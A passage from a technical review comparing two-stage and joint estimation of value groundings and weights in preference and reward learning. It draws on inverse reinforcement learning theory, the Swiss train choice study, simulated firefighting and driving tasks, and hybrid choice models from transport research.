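In the evacuation example, suppose the firefighter with a weight of 0.6 chooses with some randomness, following the Bradley-Terry formula. He contains the fire 52.5% of the time, but with the faulty evacuation score the same weight predicts 48%. D is then only 0.004 and c is about 0.31, so the squared error is at most 0.026 and the weight can be off by at most 0.16. The weight that reproduces his behaviour under the faulty score is 0.75, so a gap of less than five percentage points between his actual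 and predicted choices causes an error of 0.15 in the weight.

The bound is weak when two values are closely related, because shifting weight from one to the other then hardly changes any choice, so c is close to zero. The theorem also requires c to be positive in every state, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails. The bound is therefore more useful for one-off choices than for whole trajectories.

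They also prove that, for any dataset with continuous actions, there can be a human who differs only slightly from the assumed model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This human's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. In their experiments with simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. The theorem for continuous actions doesn't cover Firefighters or Roadworld, where agents choose from a short list of actions.

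Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They compare reward functions using a distance that is zero when both rank all policies the same way. For the common models in which agents choose with some randomness, they find that a departure from the model is safe exactly when the agent's behaviour is what the model would predict for some reward function close to the true one.

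A mixed score can meet this condition perfectly and still give the wrong priorities, so a guarantee about the total reward does not ensure that the weights are correct. In the example with weights of 0.71 and 0.29, the fitted total equals the true total for every trip, which makes the distance between the two reward functions zero.

Their negative theorems apply less directly. One shows that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can accompany a very large error in the inferred reward. Roughly, two agents with opposite but very weak preferences both act almost at random, so their behaviour looks nearly the same. But the theorem assumes that the learner considers every reward function of some fixed size, and a learner that can only adjust two or three weights considers far fewer.

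Two other theorems show that a slightly wrong discount rate (how much less the agent cares about later rewards) or slightly wrong transition probabilities can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid these results too, provided the set still contains the true reward. A fixed grounding is such a restriction, but an error in the grounding can remove the true reward from the set. Learning only the weights may therefore protect against a wrong model of behaviour, but it relies on the grounding being correct.

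If the learner is wrong about how randomly the agent chooses, all the weights change by the same factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this factor as the ratio of the agent's true consistency to the assumed consistency. The error is harmless because rescaling the weights cancels the factor, as long as the fit didn't force them to sum to one beforehand.

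The closest theory to fitting weights on faulty scores comes from Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. They study a learner that can't observe the true state of the world and has to estimate it with an imperfect model. The errors in these estimates distort the features of each trajectory, and the learner then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the distorted features. Their bound on the error in the fitted parameters has three parts:

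- a sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons;
- an error from the distorted features, which more comparisons don't directly reduce;
- an error from a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when the features hardly vary in some direction.

The last two parts together grow with the square root of the error in the state estimates. The second half of the proof shouldn't depend on why the features are wrong, so the same pattern should hold when the features are learned value scores. This suggests that more observed choices improve the weights up to some point, after which the money is better spent on the grounding.

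The bound is far too loose to estimate where that point lies, because one of its constants shrinks exponentially with the length of the trajectory and the size of the rewards. For 50 steps with rewards of up to 1, that constant would be below e⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Regressions on machine-made variables

Economists face nearly the same problem when they use a program to extract a variable from text or images and then put it into a regression. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, call this the two-step strategy. They find that when errors in the extracted variable and ordinary sampling error have effects of similar size, the confidence intervals have the correct width but the wrong centre.

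A narrow interval around a value's weight therefore doesn't show that the grounding is good. Suppose the true weight is 0.5 and noise in the scores moves the estimate to 0.31. With 100 choices, the interval might be 0.31 plus or minus 0.2, which just includes the true weight. With 10,000 choices, it would be 0.31 plus or minus 0.02, and the researcher would be more confident in the wrong answer.

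Battaglia and colleagues found that first-step errors had large effects on estimates from real data. In one dataset, a language model trained on thousands of human labels marked which job advertisements offered remote work. Although the classifier was highly accurate, when they regressed wages on its labels for each occupation, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals. In a study of chief executives, when they kept only 10% of the information about how each executive spent their time, the gap between the two-step estimates and those from a joint fit grew, but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide.

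An error in one variable also affects the weights on the others. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) analyzes a simple case where the variable of interest is exact and only a control variable is noisy. The estimate is still biased, by an amount that depends on the noise variance and on how strongly the control is related to both the outcome and the variable of interest. In a value system, a badly measured sustainability score can therefore distort the weight on efficiency, even if efficiency is measured exactly with a clock.

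*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* warns that errors in machine-extracted variables can interact and make the coefficients of a multivariable medical survival model wrong, even if the extracted data reproduce the overall survival curve. By the same reasoning, good accuracy on each value separately doesn't show that the weights are right.

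The exact formulas apply only to linear fits. The size of the bias will differ here because choices are yes-or-no outcomes and Algorithm 2 also has to solve a planning problem, but the causes and remedies are the same.

### Checking and correcting the weights

A researcher can find out how much her own results depend on the grounding, and can often reduce the error:

1. *Inject known errors.* Simulate agents with known weights who act on the current scores. Then distort the scores, for example by replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of one value's score with another's or by adding noise, and infer the weights from the distorted scores. This shows which errors would change the conclusions. Use the accuracy on held-out comparisons to judge which sizes are realistic.
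2. *Resample the grounding.* Draw the expert comparisons again with replacement, retrain the grounding, and refit the weights, perhaps 100 times. Resample whole experts if there are enough of them, because one expert's judgments may share a mistake. Changing only the random seed isn't enough, since every run would learn from the same labels.
3. *Collect a small set of trusted labels.* Choose trips at random and measure each value as carefully as possible, for example with a fuel meter or a panel of experts who discuss each case. Use these measurements to correct the learned scores, and then fit the weights again.
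4. *Count the changes in order.* Repeat the correction and the fit on resampled comparisons, trusted labels and choices, and report how often each pair of values changes places.

Adding noise in the first step also gives a clue about the effect of noise that is already there. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, noise with a variance of 0.25 had lowered a true weight of 0.5 to 0.31. Adding the same amount again lowers it to 0.22, and adding it once more lowers it to 0.17. This trend suggests that the weight would be higher without noise, and statisticians extend it back to zero noise to estimate that weight, a method called simulation extrapolation. The method needs an estimate of the existing noise and tends to correct too little. Extending a straight line back from the first two results gives 0.39, which is better than 0.31 but still well below 0.5.

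Resampling alone doesn't move the centre of the estimates towards the truth. If all the experts believe that fast trips are green, every resampled grounding will contain that mistake, and the inferred weights will vary little between resamples. Using trusted labels is the only step here that can correct a shared mistake, and only if the people who produce the labels don't make the same mistake.

Regression calibration is one way to use the labels. It replaces each learned score with the best prediction of the true score. To get this prediction, the researcher regresses the trusted scores for one value on the learned scores for all the values. In the noise example, the corrected score would be 0.59 times the noisy score plus 0.33 times the other value's score. Fitting the weights with the corrected scores gives 0.5 and 0.5 again.

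The same regression undoes mixing. For the learned sustainability score that was 30% efficiency, it would return 1.43 times the learned score minus 0.43 times efficiency, which is the true sustainability score. The regression needs to include the learned scores of the other values, because with only the sustainability score, the researcher could correct its scale but couldn't remove the efficiency from it.

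Regression calibration recovers the true weights in a linear model if there are enough data. The Cox regression paper notes that it is only approximately right for other models, and that its accuracy depends on the size of the errors and the curvature of the model. The correction is therefore worth testing on the simulated agents from the first step before it is used on people.

If the errors are pure noise of known variance, the researcher can subtract that variance from the variance of the noisy score before solving for the weights. In the example, 1.25 minus 0.25 gives the true score's variance of 1, and the weights again come out equal. This method doesn't work for mixing, and it overcorrects if the noise estimate is too high.

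The trusted set can be fairly small. With 100 trips in the noise example, the coefficient of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.05, which adds about 0.04 of uncertainty to the corrected weight. With 25 trips, that uncertainty roughly doubles. Battaglia and colleagues likewise designed their correction for cases where the hand-checked sample is much smaller than the full dataset. For yes-or-no labels, they use the sample to estimate how often the program wrongly answers yes. Their other remedy is to fit the extracted variable and the regression together.

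Suppose the corrected efficiency weight is 0.55 and the refits vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. Sustainability would then have the larger weight in about 16% of the refits. A useful report would give the weight, its range, this percentage and the errors that the refits covered. It would also give the size of the remaining error needed to change which value has the larger weight. For example, if the fitted sustainability weight is 0.60 and the efficiency score is correct, efficiency actually matters more to the driver if more than a sixth of the sustainability score is made up of efficiency.

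## Learning groundings and weights together

Joint learning uses an agent's overall choices to adjust the scores as well as the weights. This matters most when the value-specific comparisons are yes-or-no answers, because those answers don't determine how far apart the scores are, and whether any weights fit the agent's choices can depend on those distances.

### Two groundings that pass every comparison

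Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues demonstrate this with three options and two values in the supplement to their study of whole societies. The options could be a fast road, a green road and a middle road. A driver ranks the fast road first, the middle road second and the green road last on efficiency, and reverses that order on sustainability. Overall, she ranks the fast road first, the green road second and the middle road last.

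Here are two groundings, with efficiency first in each pair of scores:

| Road | First grounding | Second grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Green | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |

Both rank the roads correctly on each value, so both have perfect coherence. They differ only in how sustainable the middle road is compared with the other two.

Let w be the weight on efficiency and 1 − w the weight on sustainability. In either grounding, the fast road ranks above the green road only if w is above 0.5. In the first grounding, the middle road's total is 0.3 for any weights, so the green road ranks above it only if 1 − w > 0.3, which means w is below 0.7. Any w between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore reproduces the driver's ranking in this grounding. With w = 0.6, for example, the totals are 0.6 for the fast road, 0.4 for the green road and 0.3 for the middle road.

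In the second grounding, the middle road's total is 0.3w + 0.7(1 − w), or 0.7 − 0.4w. The green road beats it if

1 − w > 0.7 − 0.4w,

which requires w to be below 0.5. But w also has to be above 0.5, so no weights work. A two-stage learner that happened to arrive at the second grounding would be stuck with it, and nothing in the value-specific comparisons would have warned against it.

The same reasoning applies to any middle road. If the middle road scores a and b, the green road leads it by (1 − b)(1 − w) − aw. This lead shrinks as w grows, so it is largest just above w = 0.5, where it is positive only if a + b is less than 1. The driver's overall ranking therefore implies that the middle road must be a poor compromise, which is information about the grounding that joint learning can use.

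It doesn't determine the weights, though. Middle-road scores of 0.6 and 0.1 also satisfy the condition, but then w must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Graded comparisons would have kept even a two-stage learner from choosing the second grounding.

The argument also assumes that the driver adds up weighted scores. Suppose the second grounding is correct, but she avoids the middle road because she once had an accident there. A joint learner would lower the road's efficiency or sustainability score to explain a choice that has nothing to do with either. A two-stage learner would fail to fit her choices, so the researcher would at least see that something was missing.

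Data from more people can help. The model can fit a driver who likes the middle road best only if a + b is greater than 1. No shared grounding can explain both drivers, so a researcher who finds both in her data has to give up either the shared grounding or the weighted sum.

### Why choices alone can't do the job

If choices can correct a grounding, it is tempting to learn everything from them and skip the value-specific comparisons. But as the mixed sustainability score showed, scores with different meanings can produce the same totals. Let E be a trip's efficiency score and S its sustainability score. For a driver who weights them 2/3 and 1/3,

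(2/3)E + (1/3)S = (2/3) × (E + S)/2 + (1/3) × E.

On the right, the larger weight applies to the average of the two scores and the smaller one to efficiency alone. We could not tell from any record of choices which score should be called "efficiency".

The substitution works for every driver who cares at least as much about efficiency as about sustainability, but it would give the others a negative weight on E. Forbidding negative weights therefore rules out these new scores only if the data include drivers who care more about sustainability than efficiency. Even with such data, the learner can still swap the names of two scores.

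Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) give the general version for weights that may be negative in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They study models in which all users share a set of scores and each user has personal weights. Any invertible transformation of the scores leaves every prediction unchanged if the weights are adjusted to undo it. They conclude that a single score from such a model has no meaning of its own.

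Value-specific comparisons tie each score to the value it is supposed to measure. On the two routes from the driving example, the average score is −1.90 for the city and −1.65 for the highway. If a learner labeled this average "efficiency", a single comparison would reveal the mistake, because the city route is faster but has the lower average. If it labeled the average "sustainability", it would still rank these two routes correctly, as mixed scores often do. The comparisons therefore need to include pairs where one route is much more efficient but slightly less sustainable, which the average ranks wrongly.

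A joint fit can also memorise its training data. Eldagla and colleagues compared methods on people's choices between answers written by language models. LoRe, which learns shared scores and personal weights from overall choices, reproduced 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but predicted only about 61% of new ones. A general reward model that was not fitted to these users predicted 64%. The team's own method, which penalises large rewards, reached 72.5% on training choices and 67% on new ones. Removing its personal weights changed accuracy on new choices by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the improvement came from what the users had in common.

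### Coherence first, choices second

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues deal with this by ranking their two goals. They first make the grounding as coherent as possible, and only then look for the groups and weights that best account for people's choices. Mathematicians call this a bi-level problem, because the solution to one optimisation problem limits the other.

They average coherence over agents for each value, and then over the values, so an agent with five comparisons counts as much as one with five hundred. Coherence depends only on which of two scores is higher, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10.

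Representativeness is the same calculation for overall choices, using the weights assigned to each agent. If an agent makes nine choices, each wrong prediction lowers that agent's share of correctly predicted choices by 0.111.

Giving every agent separate weights would make representativeness high but would produce a long list of value systems. The method therefore sorts agents into groups with shared weights and measures how distinct the groups are. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups would choose differently. The quantity to maximise is

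conciseness / (1 − representativeness),

an adaptation of the Dunn index from cluster analysis. It rewards groups that represent their members well and differ clearly from one another.

Because coherence comes first, overall choices should affect the grounding only where the value-specific comparisons do not determine it. In the road example, this applies to the distances between scores. In a real dataset, it also applies to every pair of options that nobody has judged.

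### How the algorithm works

The algorithm alternates between assigning agents to groups and fitting the model:

1. Create a neural network for each value, a set of weights for each group, and a small penalty λ for each value.
2. Assign each agent to the group whose weights best reproduce that agent's choices.
3. Adjust the networks and the weights together to reduce the loss on overall choices, minus a term for the separation between groups, plus each value's λ times its loss on the value-specific comparisons.
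4. Check each value's coherence against the best level reached so far. If it has fallen, raise that value's λ in proportion to its loss. If it is still at its best, lower λ very slightly.
5. Go back to step 2.

(The formula in the paper has a minus sign before the penalties, which would reward an incoherent grounding. The algorithm listing in the follow-up has the correct plus sign.)

The penalties have to rise because they start too small to keep the scores accurate. In the train study below, each λ starts at 0.01. A useless score that rates all options equally has a loss of 0.693, so replacing a perfect time score with a useless one adds only about 0.007 to the total loss. Fitting would favor that replacement if it reduced the loss on overall choices by slightly more than that. But each fitting step raises λ by 0.005 times the score's loss, so after 300 steps with a useless score, λ would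 be above 1. The useless score would then add about 0.7 to the total, as much as the loss on overall choices when a model guesses.

The comparison loss can't reach zero with yes-or-no answers, however good the scores are, so λ would rise forever if it rose whenever the loss was above zero. Making λ depend on coherence instead avoids this, because coherence can reach 1.

Alternating between the two steps can leave the algorithm stuck with a poor set of groups. An outer loop therefore keeps several candidate solutions, occasionally adds or removes a group or randomly changes the networks, and refines the result. With only one group, no assignment is needed, so the algorithm only fits the model and updates the penalties.

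### The Swiss train study

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the survey of 388 Swiss train travellers. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* that the survey was about the introduction of a tilting train. Each traveller made nine choices, each between two hypothetical versions of a trip they had reported. The versions differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains).

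No traveller answered questions about values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices and derived the value-specific comparisons from the timetable and the fare. The faster route was better on time, and the cheaper route was better on cost. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both a shorter headway and fewer changes. In the 28% of choices where a route was better on only one of these, the model could rank either route as more comfortable.

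Everyone's answers came from the same rules, so everyone agreed on what the values meant. A coherence of 1 was possible for time and cost, and for the labelled part of comfort.

They compared four ways of fitting a single value system to all the travellers:

| Method | Representativeness | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) | Weights (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.750 | 1, 1, 1 | Not reported |
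| Joint, rising penalties | 0.807 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.99 |
| Joint, penalties fixed at 0.01 | 0.895 | 0.642, 0.899, 0.949 | 0.154, 0.349, 0.497 |
| One reward, no values | 0.964 | About 0.5 or lower | None |

The two-stage method reproduced about 6.8 of a typical traveller's nine choices, and joint learning with rising penalties reproduced about 7.3. The difference is much larger than the variation between ten repetitions, which was 0.01 or less for both methods. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take this difference as experimental proof that groundings and weights have to be learned together.

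The joint learner's gain of 0.057 is weaker evidence for joint learning than it seems. The gain amounts to about 200 of the 3,492 choices, and roughly 980 choices had no comfort label, so getting an extra fifth of those right would account for all of it. The two-stage learner had to predict which of the unlabelled routes was more comfortable, while the joint learner could use the route the traveller took. Asking the travellers which route they found more comfortable might have closed much of the gap without joint learning.

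The two-stage grounding also trained for longer, with 20,000 steps compared with 5,000 for the joint method. Longer training widens the gaps between scores, so the two groundings may have differed in scale for reasons unrelated to joint learning.

In the third row, the fixed penalty was too weak to keep the grounding accurate. The learned time score ranked the slower route above the faster one in 36% of comparisons, although travel time was one of its inputs. Because the score is such a poor measure of time, we can't use its weight of 0.154 to judge how much travellers care about time, even though that weight looks more believable than zero.

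The last row gives the result without any value-specific data. The reward reproduced nearly all the choices, but its parts were no better than guesses about time, cost or comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. Another possible explanation is that the model memorised the choices, since networks of the size they describe have roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers and there were only 3,492 choices to fit. The paper describes no held-out choices for this study, so all four scores probably measure how well the models fit the training data. Such scores can be misleading, as LoRe's drop from 99.5% to 61% shows.

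### What the comfort weight means

Other analyses of Swiss rail choices contradict the weights of 0, 0 and 0.99, which, taken at face value, mean that Swiss travellers care about comfort and are indifferent to time and money. Muñoz and colleagues fitted an ordinary choice model to the same survey, with a separate coefficient for each attribute. Longer travel times and higher fares both made a route less attractive, with t-ratios of −8.96 and −5.66 (anything beyond about −2 is conventionally significant). Both effects became stronger when the researchers removed the most unusual tenth of the choices, so a few odd answers can't explain them. *Thresholds in choice behaviour and the size of travel time savings* (2014) also found significant effects of time, cost and headway in about 1,600 choices by some 180 Swiss rail commuters.

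The most likely explanation is that the comfort score absorbed some of the travellers' concern for time and money. Each value's network received all four attributes of a route, so the comfort score could depend on the fare.

One choice from the survey shows how this could happen. A leisure traveller had two options:

| | Time | Fare | Headway | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen route | 274 minutes | 41 francs | 30 minutes | 1 |
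| Rejected route | 233 minutes | 45 francs | 30 minutes | 0 |

The chosen route's only advantage was that it was 4 francs cheaper. Because the headways were equal, neither route was better on both parts of comfort, so the rule gave the pair no comfort label. A joint learner that puts all the weight on comfort can explain this choice by rating the slower trip with the extra change as more comfortable. Its coherence would still be 1, because no comparison contradicts that rating.

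A researcher could check for this by varying only a route's fare and seeing whether its comfort score changes. She could also give the comfort network only headway and the number of changes as inputs, so it could not respond to the fare. That would work well for trains, where the attributes divide neatly between the values, but less well where one attribute matters to several values. For example, a traveller may reasonably find a four-hour trip less comfortable than a two-hour one.

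Even a comfort score that passed these checks would depend on how comfort was defined. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined it by headway and changes, and the survey had no data on crowding or seats. Someone who dislikes long waits because they waste time would count as caring about comfort. Perfect coherence means that the networks learned the researchers' definitions, but the travellers might not accept those definitions.

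There are also no true weights to compare with the learned ones. In the table of four methods, each row has higher representativeness than the one before, but its scores measure the values no better, and sometimes worse. A better fit to people's choices is therefore not evidence that a method has learned their priorities more accurately. To get that evidence, a researcher could run a simulation that keeps the real pairs of routes, generates choices from weights she picked, and again leaves out 28% of the comfort labels. She could then see which method came closest to those weights.

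### Three groups of travellers

With more than one group, the rising penalties gave more plausible results. The algorithm always used as many groups as it was allowed, from two to twelve, so someone had to choose the number. The Dunn index was best with two groups, but two groups represented the travellers hardly better than one group did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three, which raised representativeness to 0.845.

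They also fitted three groups with the penalties fixed at 0.01:

| Penalties | Travellers | Time | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Rising | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Rising | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Fixed | 166 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Fixed | 149 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Fixed | 73 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Under the fixed penalties, the group that put time first disappears. Averaged over all travellers, the weight on time falls from 0.18 to 0.05 and the weight on cost rises from 0.13 to 0.40. Representativeness increases only from 0.845 to 0.864, or about one more correct choice in fifty. A setting that hardly affects the predictions can therefore greatly change how much people appear to care about each value.

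The problem is visible in coherence, which drops to 0.916 for time, 0.788 for cost and 0.901 for comfort with the fixed penalties. The cost score, whose average weight tripled, ranks the more expensive route as the cheaper one in about a fifth of comparisons. The weights and representativeness alone don't show this error.

The best evidence for the groups found with rising penalties comes from information the algorithm didn't use. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that put time first but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the group that put cost first but 8% of the whole sample. People in the cost group also had lower incomes and less access to a car. These differences are what one would expect if the weights reflect how much people care about time and cost.

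The business result is fairly solid, since about 20 of the 37 business travellers ended up in a group of 88. The shopping result depends on about six people, when three would be expected by chance. Both patterns appeared in all ten repetitions, but the repetitions used the same travellers, so they show that the algorithm is stable and add no new evidence about people. The patterns also don't support the exact weights, because a group could contain many business travellers whether its true weight on time was 0.5 or 0.9.

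### Asking new questions while learning to act

In sequential tasks, there is another way for a learned grounding to fail. A program that acts on learned rewards will look for behaviour that scores highly, and it may find some that scores highly only by mistake. In their follow-up on sequential decisions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore keep asking for comparisons while the program learns to act:

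1. Learn a first grounding, groups and weights from a fixed set of comparisons, until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85.
2. Let the program practise in the simulation, using the learned rewards with the weights of one group at a time.
3. At regular intervals, pick pairs of trajectories from this practice and show them to randomly selected agents. Each agent judges every pair once for each value and once overall.
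4. Update the grounding, groups and weights with the new answers, recalculate the rewards for past practice, and continue from step 2.

Here the penalties start at 1 instead of 0.01, and the method raises the penalty only for the value that has fallen furthest below its best coherence. It also replaces answers of 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9, so the score gap that best fits a clear preference is 2.2 points, whereas before it had no upper limit. This stops the scores from growing indefinitely, but it also makes large and small differences more similar in size.

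Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared the full method with two others: their own joint method restricted to the fixed comparisons, and PbMORL. PbMORL also uses answers to new questions, but it needs a respondent who can judge trajectories under any weights the program specifies. In the full method, agents answer questions only about their own priorities.

The tests used Firefighters, with 15 simulated agents, and a driving simulation with 28. In the driving simulation, a car has to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy areas (comfort). These are the results on held-out comparisons, averaged over ten runs:

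| Simulation and method | Representativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, fixed comparisons | 0.915 | Professionalism 0.860, proximity 0.858 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 0.922 | Professionalism 0.863, proximity 0.920 |
| Firefighters, full method | 0.968 | Professionalism 0.967, proximity 0.951 |
| Driving, fixed comparisons | 0.771 | Achievement 0.775, safety 0.682, comfort 0.628 |
| Driving, PbMORL | 0.890 | Achievement 0.884, safety 0.750, comfort 0.649 |
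| Driving, full method | 0.908 | Achievement 0.886, safety 0.883, comfort 0.748 |

The full method did best on every measure, though its lead over PbMORL on achievement is too small to be meaningful. Its largest advantage was in safety. In the driving simulation, it still misordered a quarter of the held-out comparisons for comfort.

The version with fixed comparisons failed badly when a program acted on its rewards. In Firefighters, it had reproduced more than 91% of the agents' overall preferences, but for at least one set of weights, its best policy scored about 47 points below the best possible policy. Good policies in this simulation earn between 4 and 8 points, so the program must have scored near −40; the worst possible score for a 50-step episode is −50. The corresponding shortfall was 1.2 points for PbMORL and 0.17 for the full method.

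Preparing equipment that is already prepared, for example, earns −1 on both values. If a learned reward wrongly made this action attractive, the program could repeat it for the whole episode. The fixed comparisons may include few such episodes, so the mistake would hardly affect accuracy on held-out pairs. Once agents see an episode like this and judge it poor, the learner can correct the reward.

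The improvement required 1.32 million judged pairs, almost 900 times as many as the 1,500 in the fixed dataset. With the published settings, the Firefighters program asks each of 11 agents about 300 pairs every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. PbMORL needed a similar number, which makes it the fairer comparison. Simulated agents answer instantly, but no group of people could answer this many questions, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer.

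The full method's policies were close to the best possible but often fell slightly short. In Firefighters, an average of 47.1% of the group weights led to a policy on the true frontier of best trade-offs, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. The largest shortfall was only 0.17 points, so most of the misses were probably harmless for behaviour.

They matter more when interpreting the weights. The full method sometimes found two groups with different weights whose policies produced identical behaviour. In the driving simulation, it found four to six groups, although the agents had 14 different sets of weights. A group's weights may therefore be a compromise between those of several kinds of agents, or one of many sets that lead to the same behaviour.

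The simulated agents had true weights, so the researchers could have measured how close the learned weights came to them, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did for their two-stage method. The follow-up reports no such comparison and doesn't include a two-stage method among its baselines. Its results support asking new questions during joint learning, but they don't show whether joint learning recovers people's priorities more accurately than learning the grounding first.

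## Two-stage and joint estimation compared in choice models, image classifiers and robots

Few studies compare two-stage and joint learning directly on value systems, and the Swiss train data had no true weights to check the results against. Other fields have faced the same choice for longer. Transport researchers face it when they estimate how much attitudes affect travel choices, and engineers face it when they build image classifiers that rely on named concepts or robots that learn what people want.

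### Attitudes in travel choices

A hybrid choice model adds an attitude, such as a liking for cars, to an ordinary model of how people choose between options. Researchers can't observe the attitude, so they infer it from survey answers. The equations that link the attitude to the answers correspond to the grounding, and the coefficient for the attitude's effect on the choice corresponds to a weight. The parallel applies only to estimation, since an attitude belongs to a person and a value score belongs to an option. Transport researchers call two-stage estimation "sequential" and joint estimation "simultaneous".

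*Estimating hybrid choice models with Biogeme* (Bierlaire, Ben-Akiva and Walker, 2026) fits the same model in two stages and jointly to a sample of 889 from a Swiss travel survey of 2009 and 2010. The travellers had gone by public transport, car, or a slow mode such as walking, and had rated nine statements, for example that fuel prices should rise to reduce congestion and pollution. The model treats each rating as a constant plus a coefficient times the person's car-centred attitude, plus noise.

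| | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the attitude on choosing the car | 3.80 | 9.79 |
| p-value of that effect | 0.101 | Below 0.001 |
| Effect of travel time, public transport | −12.3 | −12.6 |
| Effect of travel time, car | −26.2 | −27.3 |
| Computing time | 27 minutes | 90 minutes |

The researchers fixed the cost coefficient at −1, so the travel-time coefficients are values of time in money. These changed by only 2% and 4%, while the weight on the attitude more than doubled. The two p-values aren't strictly comparable because they use standard errors computed in different ways. Still, the 95% interval around the two-stage estimate (about −0.7 to 8.3) excludes the joint estimate.

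Bierlaire and colleagues conclude that joint estimation reveals a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour, but a larger weight could also be a sign of leakage. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019), which estimates hidden traits of people and of pairs of people and uses them to predict a later outcome, also reports smaller coefficients from the sequential approach. The paper suggests this may be because a joint fit in effect uses the later outcome as one more measure of the traits. In the Swiss case, that would mean treating the trip by car as a tenth survey answer, so the estimated liking for cars would partly measure driving itself.

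One can check for leakage by comparing the measurement equations before and after the joint fit. In the Swiss data, their coefficients hardly changed. The coefficient for the statement about more public transport went from −0.597 to −0.581, and the one for travelling with children went from 0.533 to 0.524. The attitude kept nearly the same meaning, so leakage probably explains little of the increase.

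A better explanation is that the two-stage procedure discarded most of what the survey revealed about each person. Its second stage predicts a traveller's attitude from five background characteristics, such as education and having car-oriented parents, and adds random variation. It no longer uses the traveller's own answers. According to the published estimates, these characteristics account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the attitude. The second stage makes the same prediction for two graduates from similar families, even if one supports higher fuel prices and the other strongly opposes them.

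The two-stage weight therefore depends on how education and family background relate to driving. If graduates drive less for some other reason, perhaps because they live closer to stations, the estimate includes that effect too. The two methods differ in both the order of estimation and the amount of data used, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

### Keeping the answers in the second stage

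One form of two-stage estimation avoids this loss. The researcher estimates the measurement equations first, then holds their coefficients fixed in the second stage, which still uses everyone's answers. In *Two-step estimation of latent trait models*, Kuha and Bakk (2023) compared this method with joint estimation on simulated data with known true coefficients. Each simulated person had two hidden traits, one of which influenced the other, and answered four or eight yes-or-no questions about each trait. They simulated 1,000 datasets in each of 48 settings.

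Here are the results for one setting with 1,000 people, four questions per trait and a true coefficient of 0.632:

| Procedure | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | +0.014 | 0.112 |
| Two-stage, answers kept | +0.009 | 0.118 |
| Scores treated as exact data | −0.244 | 0.255 |

The joint and two-stage estimates are practically the same. The procedure in the last row scores each person on each trait and then treats the scores as exact measurements, which shrinks the coefficient by 39%.

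The 39% doesn't carry over to value learning, even though Algorithm 2 also treats the learned scores as exact. In the simulation, the outcome was itself a hidden trait with an estimated score, whereas a driver's choice of road is directly observed. Kuha and Bakk describe a simple linear case in which the loss disappears, provided that the score for the cause is the best prediction of the true trait and the outcome measure is unbiased. If there are several hidden causes, the score for each one has to draw on the answers about all of them. Regression calibration needs the learned scores of the other values for the same reason.

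Sample size matters more. With 200 people, four weakly informative questions per trait and one answer much rarer than the other, the root mean squared error was 0.608 for the two-stage estimate and 0.457 for the joint one. Kuha and Bakk think the two sets of measurement equations stabilise each other when fitted together. When the true coefficient was zero, however, the two-stage estimate did slightly better, at 0.240 against 0.276. So joint estimation can help when data are scarce and the relationship is strong, and both conditions may well hold for a value system learned from a few hundred expert comparisons.

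The measurement equations in these simulations had the right form, so joint estimation had no misspecification to correct. The simulations don't cover the middle-road case, where the value-specific comparisons allowed a grounding that no weights could fit.

Two-stage and joint estimation can also give the same answer on real data. Vij and Hess (2025), in *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models*, studied 996 Australian employees who each made eight choices between job offers that differed in pay and freedom to work from home. The model sorted them into four groups. Two groups, with 54% of the employees, put no clear value on working from home. The other two valued the freedom to work from home on some days at $4,174 and $25,731 a year.

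The employees had also rated 13 statements about working from home, which the researchers reduced to three attitudes: its effects on productivity, on health and wellbeing, and on relations with colleagues and managers. The link between ratings and attitudes corresponds to the grounding. The weights are the coefficients that measure how each attitude affects the chance of belonging to each group. For example, worry about workplace relations made people much more likely to be in one of the groups that didn't value working from home.

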